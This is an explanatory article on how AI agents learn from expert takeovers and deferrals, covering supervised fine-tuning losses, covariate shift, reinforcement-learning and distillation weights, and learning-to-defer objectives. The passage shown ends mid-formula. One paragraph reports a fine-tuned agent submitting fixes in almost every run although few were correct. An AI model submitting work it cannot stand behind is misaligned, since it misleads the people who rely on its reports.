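# Learning from occasional expert interventions when an AI system can defer

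## A policy, an expert and two ways to change control

Many AI systems can call on an expert to act in their place when a case is hard. The expert may be a person or a stronger, more expensive model. For example, a classifier can pass a scan to a doctor, and a warehouse robot can wait for an operator. The system can record what the expert does, and developers can train the system on that record. Research on such training began with classifiers and robots and now extends to language-model agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a file editor or a command line.

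### A bug repair with an engineer at hand

Suppose a software agent receives a report that an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice. On each turn, the agent reads everything so far, writes some reasoning and takes one action, such as opening a file or running the tests. A senior engineer can watch and take control at any time. For twelve turns the agent searches the code of the checkout page, which does not contain the bug, and adds a check that has no effect. On turn 13 the engineer takes over, opens the code that processes the payment queue and finds that it sends a payment again after a timeout. The engineer fixes this by turn 16 and hands back control. The agent runs the full tests on turn 17 and submits the repair on turn 18.

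The example is invented, but *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar real run. A smaller model spends 29 turns failing to find a bug. A stronger model then takes over, finds the bug, and writes and tests a fix.

The *policy* is the rule that maps the history to the next action; here it is the trained language model inside the agent. The *history* is everything the system has seen so far: the bug report, every earlier action and everything the tools returned. For a language model, it also includes the model's own earlier reasoning, which the model rereads on every turn, so a wrong guess from turn 3 is still in its input on turn 12. An *action* is whatever the policy or the expert does on one turn. The *expert* is the person or stronger model that can act in the policy's place. Here it is an engineer,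 who is expensive and, despite the name, may be wrong about the bug.

The *gate* is the rule or person that decides, at each turn, whether the policy or the expert acts. In the bug repair, the gate is the engineer, who relies on judgement. A gate could also be a threshold on how uncertain the policy is. Lauffer and colleagues chose the turn of the switch at random, so in their run nobody had judged that the smaller model needed help. A gate can bring in the expert too often or too rarely. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that fewer interventions may cut costs, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished.

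A *takeover* is a stretch of the run under the expert's control, and the *prefix* is everything before it. Here the takeover covers turns 13 to 16 and the prefix covers turns 1 to 12. A *demonstration* is any recorded run, or part of one, in which the expert chose the actions. The takeover is therefore a short demonstration that starts, unusually, from the situation the agent's actions had led to.

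### Deferral, intervention, clarification and abstention

The engineer can gain control in two ways. In an *intervention*, the engineer steps in unasked, as on turn 13. In a *deferral*, the agent hands control to the engineer. People often confuse both with clarifying questions and abstentions, in which the expert never gets control.

| Event | Who starts it | Who chooses the next action | How turn 13 would look |
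|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Expert | Expert | The engineer sees the wrong file on the screen and takes the keyboard |
| Deferral | Policy | Expert | The agent stops and passes the repair to the engineer |
| Clarification | Policy | Policy | The agent asks when the double charges began, reads the answer and carries on |
| Abstention | Policy | Nobody | The agent reports that it has no repair, and the bug stays open |

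Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, distinguish clarification from deferral by who holds control, and an agent that asks a question keeps control. This difference also affects training, because a clarifying question adds the engineer's answer to the history as text but gives the policy no expert action to imitate.

Abstention and deferral are harder to tell apart, because the model's output can be identical. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines a model with a reject option as one that returns either a prediction or a special symbol for "no prediction", and adds that a human expert could then handle the rejected case. If one does, the system as a whole has deferred, even if its designers trained the model only to abstain. The value of a deferral still depends on how good the expert is at that particular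 case, whereas an abstention can carry a fixed penalty.

Real systems mix these categories. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to predict, before each step of a web task, whether the user was about to step in. It outputs one of two labels, "ask user" or "agent continue". This converts a log of unprompted interventions into a rule for when the agent should turn to the user.

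Not every interruption is an intervention, and in most interruptions the person probably gives the agent words rather than actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) lists common reasons why people interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as classified by the Claude model. In 32 percent of cases the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In only 7 percent did the person want to take the next step themselves. In another 7 percent the person had received enough help to go on alone, and the agent's log may not include what they did next.

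How often any of this happens is unsettled. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 percent. Anthropic found the opposite order in its own, much larger sample: the agent asked more often than people interrupted, especially on complex tasks. The two populations differ, and that may be the whole explanation, but neither study shows it. (A turn in these figures runs from a user's message until the agent stops. It can contain many actions, so the rates are not rates per action.)

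Baumann and colleagues use the term "pushback" for when the agent finishes and the user types that the result is wrong. Pushback follows roughly 46 percent of prompts, making it far more common than either event. It is not an intervention as defined here, because the agent still chooses the actions.

### What one run leaves on record

For each turn $t$, a full record of a run would contain the history $h_t$, the action $\hat{a}_t$ that the policy proposed, the action $a^*_t$ that the expert chose, and a marker $g_t$ for who was in control. Four turns of the bug repair would look like this.

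| Turn | History $h_t$ | Policy's action $\hat{a}_t$ | Expert's action $a^*_t$ | In control $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Bug report and turns 1–11 | Edit the checkout code | Missing | Policy |
| 13 | The same, plus turn 12 | Edit the checkout code again (proposed, never carried out) | Open the payment-queue code | Expert |
| 14 | The same, plus turn 13 | Missing | Search for the timeout setting | Expert |
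| 17 | Everything so far, including the engineer's four turns | Run the full tests | Missing | Policy |

Guo and colleagues kept records in a similar format. Twenty people each completed twenty web tasks with an agent, and the log records each step's action, who took it, the time and a snapshot of the page. They counted each unbroken stretch of human steps as one intervention, and measured how often people then returned control to the agent. Some people stepped in late and finished the task themselves, while others made a short correction and returned control. The second habit produces rows like turn 17, where the policy continues from a history it only partly generated.

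The policy's action is missing from the table on turn 14 because nobody queried the policy while the engineer was typing. The expert's action is missing on turn 12, and on every other turn under the agent's control, because recording it would be too much work. The engineer would have to read the history at each turn and write down what they would have done, while the agent went on doing something else. They would have to make eighteen decisions instead of four, when the agent was meant to save them time.

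*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, a method that asks for the expert's action in every situation the learner reaches. This is practical when the expert is always available, as in one of the paper's experiments, where the expert was a planning program that played Super Mario Bros.

A blank doesn't necessarily mean the engineer approved of the edit. In the example, the engineer did nothing on turn 12 even though the edit was wrong. The engineer may have been looking elsewhere, or may have seen that the agent was editing the wrong file and waited to see whether it would notice.

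### Why a takeover is worth training on

The usual way to train on such records is *supervised fine-tuning*. It adjusts an existing model on many recorded pairs of a history and an action, so that the model gives the recorded action a higher probability after that history. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning. By itself, it trains the model only to match the recorded actions, regardless of whether the bug was fixed.

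Complete repairs by the engineer, from first turn to last, are the obvious training data, but they don't show a policy what to do on turn 13 of a bad search. An engineer who starts from scratch goes to the payment queue early and never spends twelve turns in the checkout code. A policy trained only on these repairs makes small errors that lead it into histories its training data did not cover. It makes more errors there, which lead it further from the training data. This mismatch between the histories it trained on and the ones it reaches is called *covariate shift*. Ross and colleagues describe the worst case, in which the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long can bring four times as many. Some problems reach this bound, though not every task does.

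Lauffer and colleagues looked for the effect in software agents. They ran student models and the expert model repeatedly on ten bugs, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and measured the distance between the two sets of vectors. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept climbing. The students had already been fine-tuned on the expert's runs, so imitation had not closed the gap. A weakness of the measure is that it registers any difference between histories, so a student that took another route to a good repair would also look far from the expert.

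A takeover provides an example of recovery from the agent's own mistakes, which complete expert runs lack. In the takeover on turn 13, the example is the agent's history up to that point paired with the engineer's first action. Such examples are scarce, and the gate limits them to turns on which somebody thought help was necessary or the policy requested it.

### Three lines of research

The oldest relevant work concerns classifiers that can reject a case instead of classifying it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best possible rule for rejecting cases in a pattern-recognition system and related the error rate to the rejection rate. Under this rule, the system rejects a case when the probability of its most probable answer is below a threshold, which depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. The rule does not cover what happens to a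 case after it is rejected.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) took into account the person who receives the cases a model passes on, and called this approach *learning to defer*. Their example is a skin cancer detection model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its doubts. They simulated the human decision-makers in their experiments because data on real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

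Imitation learning in robotics and games began with sequences of actions, and DAgger added the situations that resulted from the learner's own mistakes to the training data. It assumed that the expert would always answer, and its basic form had no penalty for asking. Work on deferral included such a penalty but treated each case independently, so it did not account for how an early mistake could affect later decisions.

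Language-model agents need both, since they act over many turns and their experts are expensive. Recent papers still tend to build on one or the other. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) builds on rejection and deferral. Its agent uses a small model by default and hands a single action to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty passes a threshold. In simulated household tasks, deferring about 15 percent of decisions was enough to match the larger model working alone. However, only the threshold is fitted to data, and the small model doesn't learn from the larger model's actions. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also builds on deferral, and lets an agent hand over control while it is generating its output. Lauffer and colleagues build on DAgger and train their model on the expert's actions, but they switch control at random and the finished model works alone.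 Guo and colleagues come closer to combining the two approaches, since they use a record of interventions to train their web agents' rule for when to involve the user.

After the repair to the online shop, a developer wants to add the eighteen turns to a training set and must first decide what the training should maximise. It could be the probability of the engineer's four actions, the probability of all eighteen actions regardless of who chose them, or a joint score for agent and engineer that subtracts a penalty for each call on the engineer's time. The developer must also consider what the trained policy will do when the next double charge comes in, perhaps at night with no engineer watching. The agent may go straight to the payment queue, stop on turn 13 to hand over when no one is there, or spend twelve turns in the checkout code again because the record begins that way.

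## The likelihood objective of supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning usually maximises the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded actions. The derivation is simplest when the expert chose every action, so we first assume that the engineer repaired the online shop alone, from the bug report to the submitted fix.

### From a whole run to single tokens

Let $x$ be the bug report, $a_t$ the action on turn $t$, and $o_t$ the *observation*, meaning whatever the tools return after that action. The history $h_t$ consists of $x$ and all the actions and observations before turn $t$. On each turn the policy picks an action given the history, and the environment (here the code, the command line and the tests) returns an observation. The probability that a policy would produce the whole recorded run of $T$ turns is therefore a product with two factors per turn:

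$$p_\theta(\text{run}\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy's factor $\pi_\theta$ depends on them. The environment's factor $P$ does not, because a test result depends on the code and the command, whichever model typed it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

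$$\log p_\theta(\text{run}\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Training cannot change the second sum, so the developer can drop it without knowing anything about how the environment works. Writing $a^*_t$ for the expert's actions, maximising what remains is the same as minimising

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid h_t).$$

This is the *negative log-likelihood*, or log loss, and SFT minimises its average over all the recorded runs. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) splits the probability of a run in the same way to train agents for simulated household tasks.

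A language model writes an action one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The loss for an action of $m$ tokens splits once more:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid h_t)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\pi_\theta(a^*_{t,j}\mid h_t,a^*_{t,1},\dots,a^*_{t,j-1})$$

Suppose the engineer's action is "open payment queue", with one token per word, and the model gives the tokens these probabilities.

| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Minus the natural logarithm |
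|---|---|---|
| open | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| payment | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| queue | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Whole action | 0.045 | 3.10 |

About three quarters of the loss comes from "payment", because the model gave "checkout" a higher probability there. The next token is easy to predict only because the engineer's "payment" is already in the context. On its own, the model would have written "payment" one time in ten. If training raises that probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 1.31 and the probability of the whole action rises to 0.27.

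### Masking the observations

On disk, the run is one long string of tokens in which the engineer's commands alternate with the tools' output. The model can assign a probability to every token in it, so the developer needs a *loss mask* to mark which ones count. Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *From Novice to Expert*, write the mask as an indicator inside the sum:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{k}m_k\log\pi_\theta(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

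Here $w_k$ is the $k$-th token of the string, $w_{<k}$ is everything before it, and $m_k$ is 1 for action tokens and 0 for observation tokens. If opening the payment queue prints 400 tokens of code, those tokens add nothing to the loss, but the model still conditions on them when it predicts the next action.

Mistakes in the mask are easy to miss because training continues without an error message. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models after pretraining, recommends building the mask segment by segment while recording the run. The code should then check that the mask and the string have the same length and that at least one token counts toward the loss. In reinforcement learning, *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in the size of the training updates when the mask was missing and the environment returned unexpected text.

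The derivation shows that the environment's true probability $P$ is irrelevant to training, but it does not quite prove that masking observations is right. The language model can also predict the tools' output, and that prediction depends on $\theta$, so leaving observations out of the loss is a choice. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested the alternative in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 command-line runs, in which about 45 percent of the tokens were observations. They trained one version of each model with the usual mask and the other with a loss on both actions and observations.

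After SFT, the models trained with and without the mask performed similarly. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the model with 4 billion parameters solved 4.5 percent with the mask and 4.4 percent without it, and the model with 8 billion solved 9.2 and 7.9 percent. The results diverged only after further reinforcement learning. The smaller model then did better if it had trained on observations (7.2 against 5.6 percent). The larger one did worse on a single attempt (11.0 against 12.3 percent) but solved more tasks when it had sixteen attempts at each (27.0 against 23.6 percent). These gaps are only about two or three standard errors. Still, *What Broke & Why* seems to go too far in warning that a loss on observations produces "nonsense gradients" in SFT as well. The warning makes more sense for reinforcement learning, where an unmasked loss would reward or punish the model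 for tool output.

### What the policy copies

At its minimum, the loss makes the policy reproduce the expert's frequencies. Suppose that many recorded repairs reach the same history, and that from there engineers open the payment queue 70 percent of the time and the server log 30 percent. If the model opens the queue with probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.7$, where it equals 0.61. At $p=0.9$ the loss is 0.76, and at $p=1$ it is infinite. This holds even if the payment queue always leads to the bug and the server log never does. By the same logic, if engineers make a certain mistake in one repair out of ten, the best-fitting model makes it one time in ten too.

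Developers usually remove the worst of this by filtering. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model attempt 2,338 software repairs and kept only the 684 runs whose final fix passed the tests. They fine-tuned smaller models on those runs and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub. The share of bugs that the 4-billion-parameter model fixed rose from 11.2 to 22.9 percent, but the share of runs in which it submitted any fix rose by many more points, from 52 to 98 percent. This may well be because every training run ended with a submission, so the model had hundreds of examples of submitting and none of stopping because it had no good fix.

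The loss also gives every recorded token equal weight. In the data that Kaur and colleagues describe, each step consists of a written thought followed by a command, such as a sentence about needing to check the refrigerator for a tomato and then the instruction to open it. The thought is longer, so it makes up more of the loss, even though rewording it would do no harm and a wrong command could end the task. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to make some mistakes, and can find out which ones seriously hurt its performance only by acting in the environment, since a recording of the expert does not contain that information.

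Finally, the loss is a sum over recorded histories, so it does not constrain what the model does after any others. Two models can have the same loss on the engineer's complete repairs and still act differently after twelve turns in the checkout code. What a model does there depends on its pretraining and on how it generalises from the histories it has seen.

### How errors grow with the length of a run

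Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability per turn, measured on the expert's own histories, that the policy acts differently from the expert. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$, where each turn costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. Then

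$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the policy can depart from the expert on any of $T$ turns, so the chance that it does so at least once is at most $T\epsilon$. The other comes from covariate shift, since after the first departure the policy may perform as badly as possible on up to $T$ turns.

If an agent errs on 1 percent of turns and its errors are independent, it completes 50 turns without an error with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 percent. If each error affects only its own turn, the agent averages half a wrong turn in 50 turns and one in 100. If instead the first error makes every later turn wrong, the average is about 11 wrong turns in 50 and about 37 in 100. Real agents are somewhere in between, since an agent that opens the wrong file can often open another.

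The bound takes the error rate per turn as given. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), asked instead how good the policy becomes after training on a given number of expert runs. They found that with the log loss, its quality need not fall with the length of the run at all. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result as follows. After training on $n$ runs, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

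$$D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$D$ is the Hellinger distance between the distributions of the policy's runs and the expert's runs; it is zero when the two are identical. $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training could produce, and $|\Pi|$ is its size. The bound does not contain the run length $T$. If a score between 0 and 1 measures the quality of a complete run, the policy's expected score is at most $D$ below the expert's. For instance, with 10,000 runs and $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)=50$, $D$ is at most 0.1. The agent's success rate would then be at most ten percentage points below the engineer's, whether a task takes 20 turns or 200.

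The two results are compatible. The log loss adds up over the turns of a run, so the error per turn has to shrink as runs get longer if the whole run is to stay close to the expert's. Longer runs also provide more turns to learn from. An agent that still errs on 1 percent of turns when its tasks grow from 50 turns to 500 is outside the good case that Foster and colleagues describe.

That good case requires the recorded runs to be independent samples of the expert's complete runs. The set $\Pi$ must also not grow with $T$, which is plausible when the same parameters produce every action. The score must apply to the run as a whole. If each turn can add its own penalty, the possible gap grows in proportion to $T$, which is still better than growth in proportion to $T^2$. The choice of loss also matters, since Foster and colleagues found that log loss depends less on length than squared error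 or a simple count of mistakes does.

The most demanding condition is that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters would make it act exactly as the engineer does. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't, which is called *misspecification*. They constructed cases in which some available policy is very close to the expert, but minimising the log loss selects a different one, whose squared distance from the expert grows in proportion to the length of the run until it reaches a ceiling. Changing the loss has limited benefit. They proved that any objective that adds up a loss token by token or step by step can select a policy that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the run's length. A different estimator avoids this in theory, but it is too hard to compute in practice.

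Misspecification seems the more realistic assumption for an agent that has an expert on call. The expert is often a much larger model, and Rohatgi and colleagues list training a weak student on a powerful teacher as one likely source of misspecification. An engineer may also know things that are not in the history. But a policy that fails today might be able to represent the expert's behaviour after enough training, and this is hard to check for a large neural network.

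Experiments have not settled the matter either. Li and colleagues let their fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model act alone and measured how far its token probabilities were from the teacher's on the histories it reached. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in SFT, then rose to about 0.13 as training continued. They attribute the rise to covariate shift, but it might also be overfitting, since the model trained on the same 684 runs three times.

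### Histories, actions and weights

SFT belongs to a larger family of methods. Li and colleagues write the family's common objective as a weighted log-likelihood, here without an optional penalty for moving too far in one update:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim p_h,\;a\sim p_a(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\,w(h,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\big]$$

A developer chooses which histories to train on ($p_h$), whose actions to use as targets ($p_a$), and how much each history-action pair counts ($w$). Each update treats all three as fixed and changes only $\theta$.

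| Method | Histories from | Target actions from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Expert | Expert | 1 for every action |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | Policy | Policy | How much better than usual the run turned out |
| On-policy distillation | Policy | Policy | Log of the expert's probability for the action, minus log of the policy's |

In *policy-gradient reinforcement learning*, the policy attempts the task and training makes the actions in its better attempts more probable. Suppose the agent tries the shop repair eight times, and the two attempts that pass the tests get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. GRPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every action in the two successful attempts, even a useless one, then gets a weight of about 1.7, and every action in the other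 six gets about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. An expert's demonstration is most valuable in this case because it contains a success that the policy could not find.

*On-policy distillation* also starts from the policy's own attempts, but weights each action by the log ratio of the expert's probability of taking it to the policy's. If the agent edits the checkout code with probability 0.5 and a stronger model would do so with probability 0.05, the weight is $\log(0.05/0.5)$, or about −2.3, and training makes the edit less likely. This gives a signal on every turn, even in failed runs. But unlike DAgger, which needs only the expert's actions, it requires the expert's probabilities, which a human engineer cannot supply and which are unavailable for many commercial models.

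Li and colleagues compared the three methods in the table on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |

The comparison disadvantages GRPO, which trained on 293 tasks while the other methods drew on 2,338. GRPO's tasks are mostly moderately difficult, which should produce groups with both successes and failures, but it still barely improved either model. Plain SFT does well here despite its theoretical problems. Distillation on the policy's own histories clearly outperforms SFT only for the larger model.

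### Unequal weights for the expert's tokens

Several recent methods keep the expert's demonstrations but drop the constant weight of 1. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, adjust the weight to what the model can already do. For a given problem, the current model makes several attempts, and a checker marks each as right or wrong. If the share of correct attempts is $\zeta$, the expert's solution gets the weight

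$$W_e=W_{\min}+(1-\zeta)(W_{\max}-W_{\min}).$$

The training targets are the expert's solution and the model's correct attempts. Each correct attempt has a fixed weight, and the method rescales all the weights to sum to 1. For example, with $W_{\min}$ at 0.2, $W_{\max}$ at 1 and a weight of 0.5 for each correct attempt, the expert's solution receives about 62 percent of the total weight if one attempt in four succeeds and about 21 percent if three in four succeed. A further factor reduces the weight of solutions that the model has become more likely to produce since training began.

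RASFT also multiplies each token's weight by the probability that the model currently gives that token, an idea taken from an earlier method called DFT. The rationale is that improbable tokens are often just the expert's personal phrasing. In the three-token example, however, this works against the correction. Plain SFT pushes up the score of each recorded token in proportion to one minus its probability, so "open", "payment" and "queue" get pushes of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. With the extra factor, the pushes become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.09. The share of the total push that goes to "payment", the point of the engineer's action, drops from 60 percent to 21 percent. ProFiT, another method that Miao and colleagues tested, masks low-probability tokens altogether.

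On mathematics problems, the approach worked well. These are the average scores over six benchmarks, after training on 10,000 examples.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| SFT | 13.5 | 19.4 |
| DFT | 24.2 | 32.1 |
| RASFT | 27.7 | 32.3 |

DFT alone provides most of the improvement over SFT. RASFT adds another 3.5 points on the small model and almost nothing on the larger one. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant one lowered the small model's score by 2.2 points. The gain over DFT was larger in one coding experiment, where Llama-3.2-3B rose from 24.2 to 31.6. All of these tasks call for a single written answer, and the mathematics models had probably learned much of the material in pretraining. An engineer's takeover differs because an improbable token there is more likely to be a decision than a matter of style.

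*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) replaced token-by-token matching of the expert with a reward for each step. Each expert solution was cut into steps, and the model was shown the problem and the steps so far. It then wrote some reasoning and proposed the next step. The reward measured how much this step overlapped with the expert's, as twice the number of matching elements divided by the combined length of the two steps. Counting in words, "open payment log" against "open payment queue" would score 4/6, or 0.67. The reasoning was not scored, so the model could word it freely. SFT on 1,000 hard mathematics problems made a 7-billion-parameter model worse, while the new method improved it substantially. However, overlap in wording is a poor measure of correctness. A different but equally good step scores badly, and a command with one wrong file name scores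 well.

In terms of the weighted objective, Deng and colleagues take histories from the expert and actions from the policy, and use similarity as the weight. RASFT mixes the expert's solutions with the policy's own successes. Neither method would train the agent on turn 13 of its bad search, because the model in Deng and colleagues' method always continues from an expert's partial solution, and RASFT discards the policy's failed attempts after counting them.

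## Learning to defer on a single decision

Supervised fine-tuning gives a policy no way to defer, because all its targets are actions. On turn 13, the agent can only choose which edit to make. Adding an option to defer changes the objective. This change is easiest to follow when a run consists of a single decision, the case that research on classifiers has studied. Suppose the online shop sorts its bug reports before anyone works on them. For each report, a model either names the faulty part of the code (checkout or payment queue) or passes the report to the engineer, who names it instead.

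### The system loss and the best rule

Let $x$ be the report, $y$ the part that is really at fault, $h(x)$ the model's answer and $m$ the engineer's. The gate $r(x)$ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if the model answers. (Papers on deferral usually call the model a classifier and the gate a rejector.) The *system loss* charges for the mistakes of whoever answers:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\,(\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]+c)\big]$$

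The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The query cost $c$ is measured in errors, so $c=0.25$ means the shop would accept one more error to avoid four queries to the engineer.

The best rule follows from comparing the two options for one report. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the probability that label $k$ is correct given $x$, and $e(x)$ for the probability that the engineer is right. Answering $k$ has an expected cost of $1-\eta_k(x)$, which is lowest for the most probable label. Deferring has an expected cost of $1-e(x)+c$. The system should therefore defer when

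$$e(x)-c\;\ge\;\max_k\eta_k(x).$$

If calls are free, this means deferring whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least the model's highest class probability. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proved this version of the rule. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for a fixed classifier that may be far from ideal, which is to defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than $c$.

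The probabilities $\eta_k$ are the true ones given the report, which a trained model can only estimate. If the engineer sees only the same report, $e(x)$ cannot exceed the highest $\eta_k(x)$, because no strategy is more accurate than always naming the most probable label. A model that knew the true probabilities would never need that engineer. Deferral is useful because real models estimate these probabilities imperfectly, or because the expert knows something that is missing from $x$, such as last week's change to the payment queue.

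A system that defers whenever the model is unsure ignores $e(x)$. The examples below cover four kinds of report, assuming no penalty for deferring and a confidence threshold of 0.8.

| Highest class probability | Engineer's chance of being right | Best rule | Defer below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | Defer | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | Answer | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | Defer | Answer |

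If the four kinds of report are equally common, the best rule gets 14 percent of reports wrong and the threshold gets 17.5 percent wrong. No other threshold does better. The third row matches the melanoma example of Madras and colleagues, where the model is unsure but the doctor is even less accurate.

A model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if the expert is equally likely to err on every case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) makes this point about cascades, in which a small model passes hard cases to a larger one. Madras and colleagues similarly proved that if the expert's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to rejection with a fixed penalty, equal to that constant loss plus the query cost. ReDAct's uncertainty threshold for its household agent therefore makes sense if the larger model is about equally reliable across cases.

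Some organisations will find it easier to limit how often the system defers than to put a price on each deferral. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by capping deferrals at a share $\beta$ of cases. Under this cap, it is best to defer on the cases where $e(x)$ exceeds the highest $\eta_k(x)$ by the most.

### A likelihood with an option to pass

The system loss says what to aim for, but it counts errors, and a small change in the model's parameters usually changes no count at all. Gradient training needs something smoother. Madras and colleagues began with a likelihood, much as SFT does. They gave each case $i$ a variable $s_i$, equal to 1 if the model says PASS, and wrote the probability of the correct labels as

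$$\prod_i p_M(y_i\mid x_i)^{1-s_i}\;p_D(y_i\mid x_i,z_i)^{s_i}.$$

Here $p_M$ is the model's probability for the correct label and $p_D$ is the decision-maker's, which may draw on extra information $z_i$. The exponents pick out one of the two. Since the model has to learn when to pass, it also outputs a deferral probability $\pi_i$, and training minimises the expected log loss, here with a charge $\gamma$ for each deferral:

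$$\sum_i\Big[(1-\pi_i)\big(-\log p_M(y_i\mid x_i)\big)+\pi_i\big(-\log p_D(y_i\mid x_i,z_i)+\gamma\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the fault is in the payment queue, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.3 while the engineer gives it 0.9. Their log losses are 1.20 and 0.11. If there is no penalty for calling the engineer, the expected loss is 0.65 when the deferral probability $\pi$ is 0.5 and 0.22 when $\pi$ is 0.9, so training raises $\pi$ for reports like this one. The formula needs a probability from the engineer, who in practice may give only an answer.

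Madras and colleagues trained one version by drawing each $s_i$ at random with probability $\pi_i$ and computing gradients through a smooth approximation of that draw. They suggest blocking the gate's gradients from reaching the classifier, so that the classifier still predicts well by itself. In a simpler version, the system deferred when an existing model's score fell between two thresholds.

Their tests used records of criminal defendants and of patients, with simulated decision-makers that had one fact hidden from the model. In one test they flipped 30 percent of the decision-maker's answers for a subgroup, younger defendants in one dataset and men in the other. This left the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model, yet the best combination of the two outperformed both. The gate had learned to defer more often on the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable. The version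 with two thresholds cannot do this, because it uses only the model's score and not the details of the case. These results show that training with this objective can detect a weakness that the experimenters built in, but real people's weaknesses may follow less regular patterns.

### Deferral as an extra class

A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it exactly also gives the best decisions under the true loss. Mozannar and Sontag showed that a *mixture-of-experts loss*, a version of the expected log loss for more than two classes, is not consistent. The model's loss is measured by log loss, while the expert's is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the two are on different scales. If the class probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the model's expected log loss is at best 0.61. An engineer who is right 60 percent of the time has an expected loss of 0.4, so the minimiser defers to the engineer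 even though the model is more accurate. In their experiments, the system instead learned never to defer, as the network's log loss on its training images approached zero while the expert's loss stayed constant.

Their alternative treats deferral as one more class. The model produces a score for each of the $K$ labels and one for deferring, written $\perp$. A softmax, the function that language models also use to choose among tokens, converts the $K+1$ scores into outputs $p$ that sum to 1. The loss on one example is

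$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

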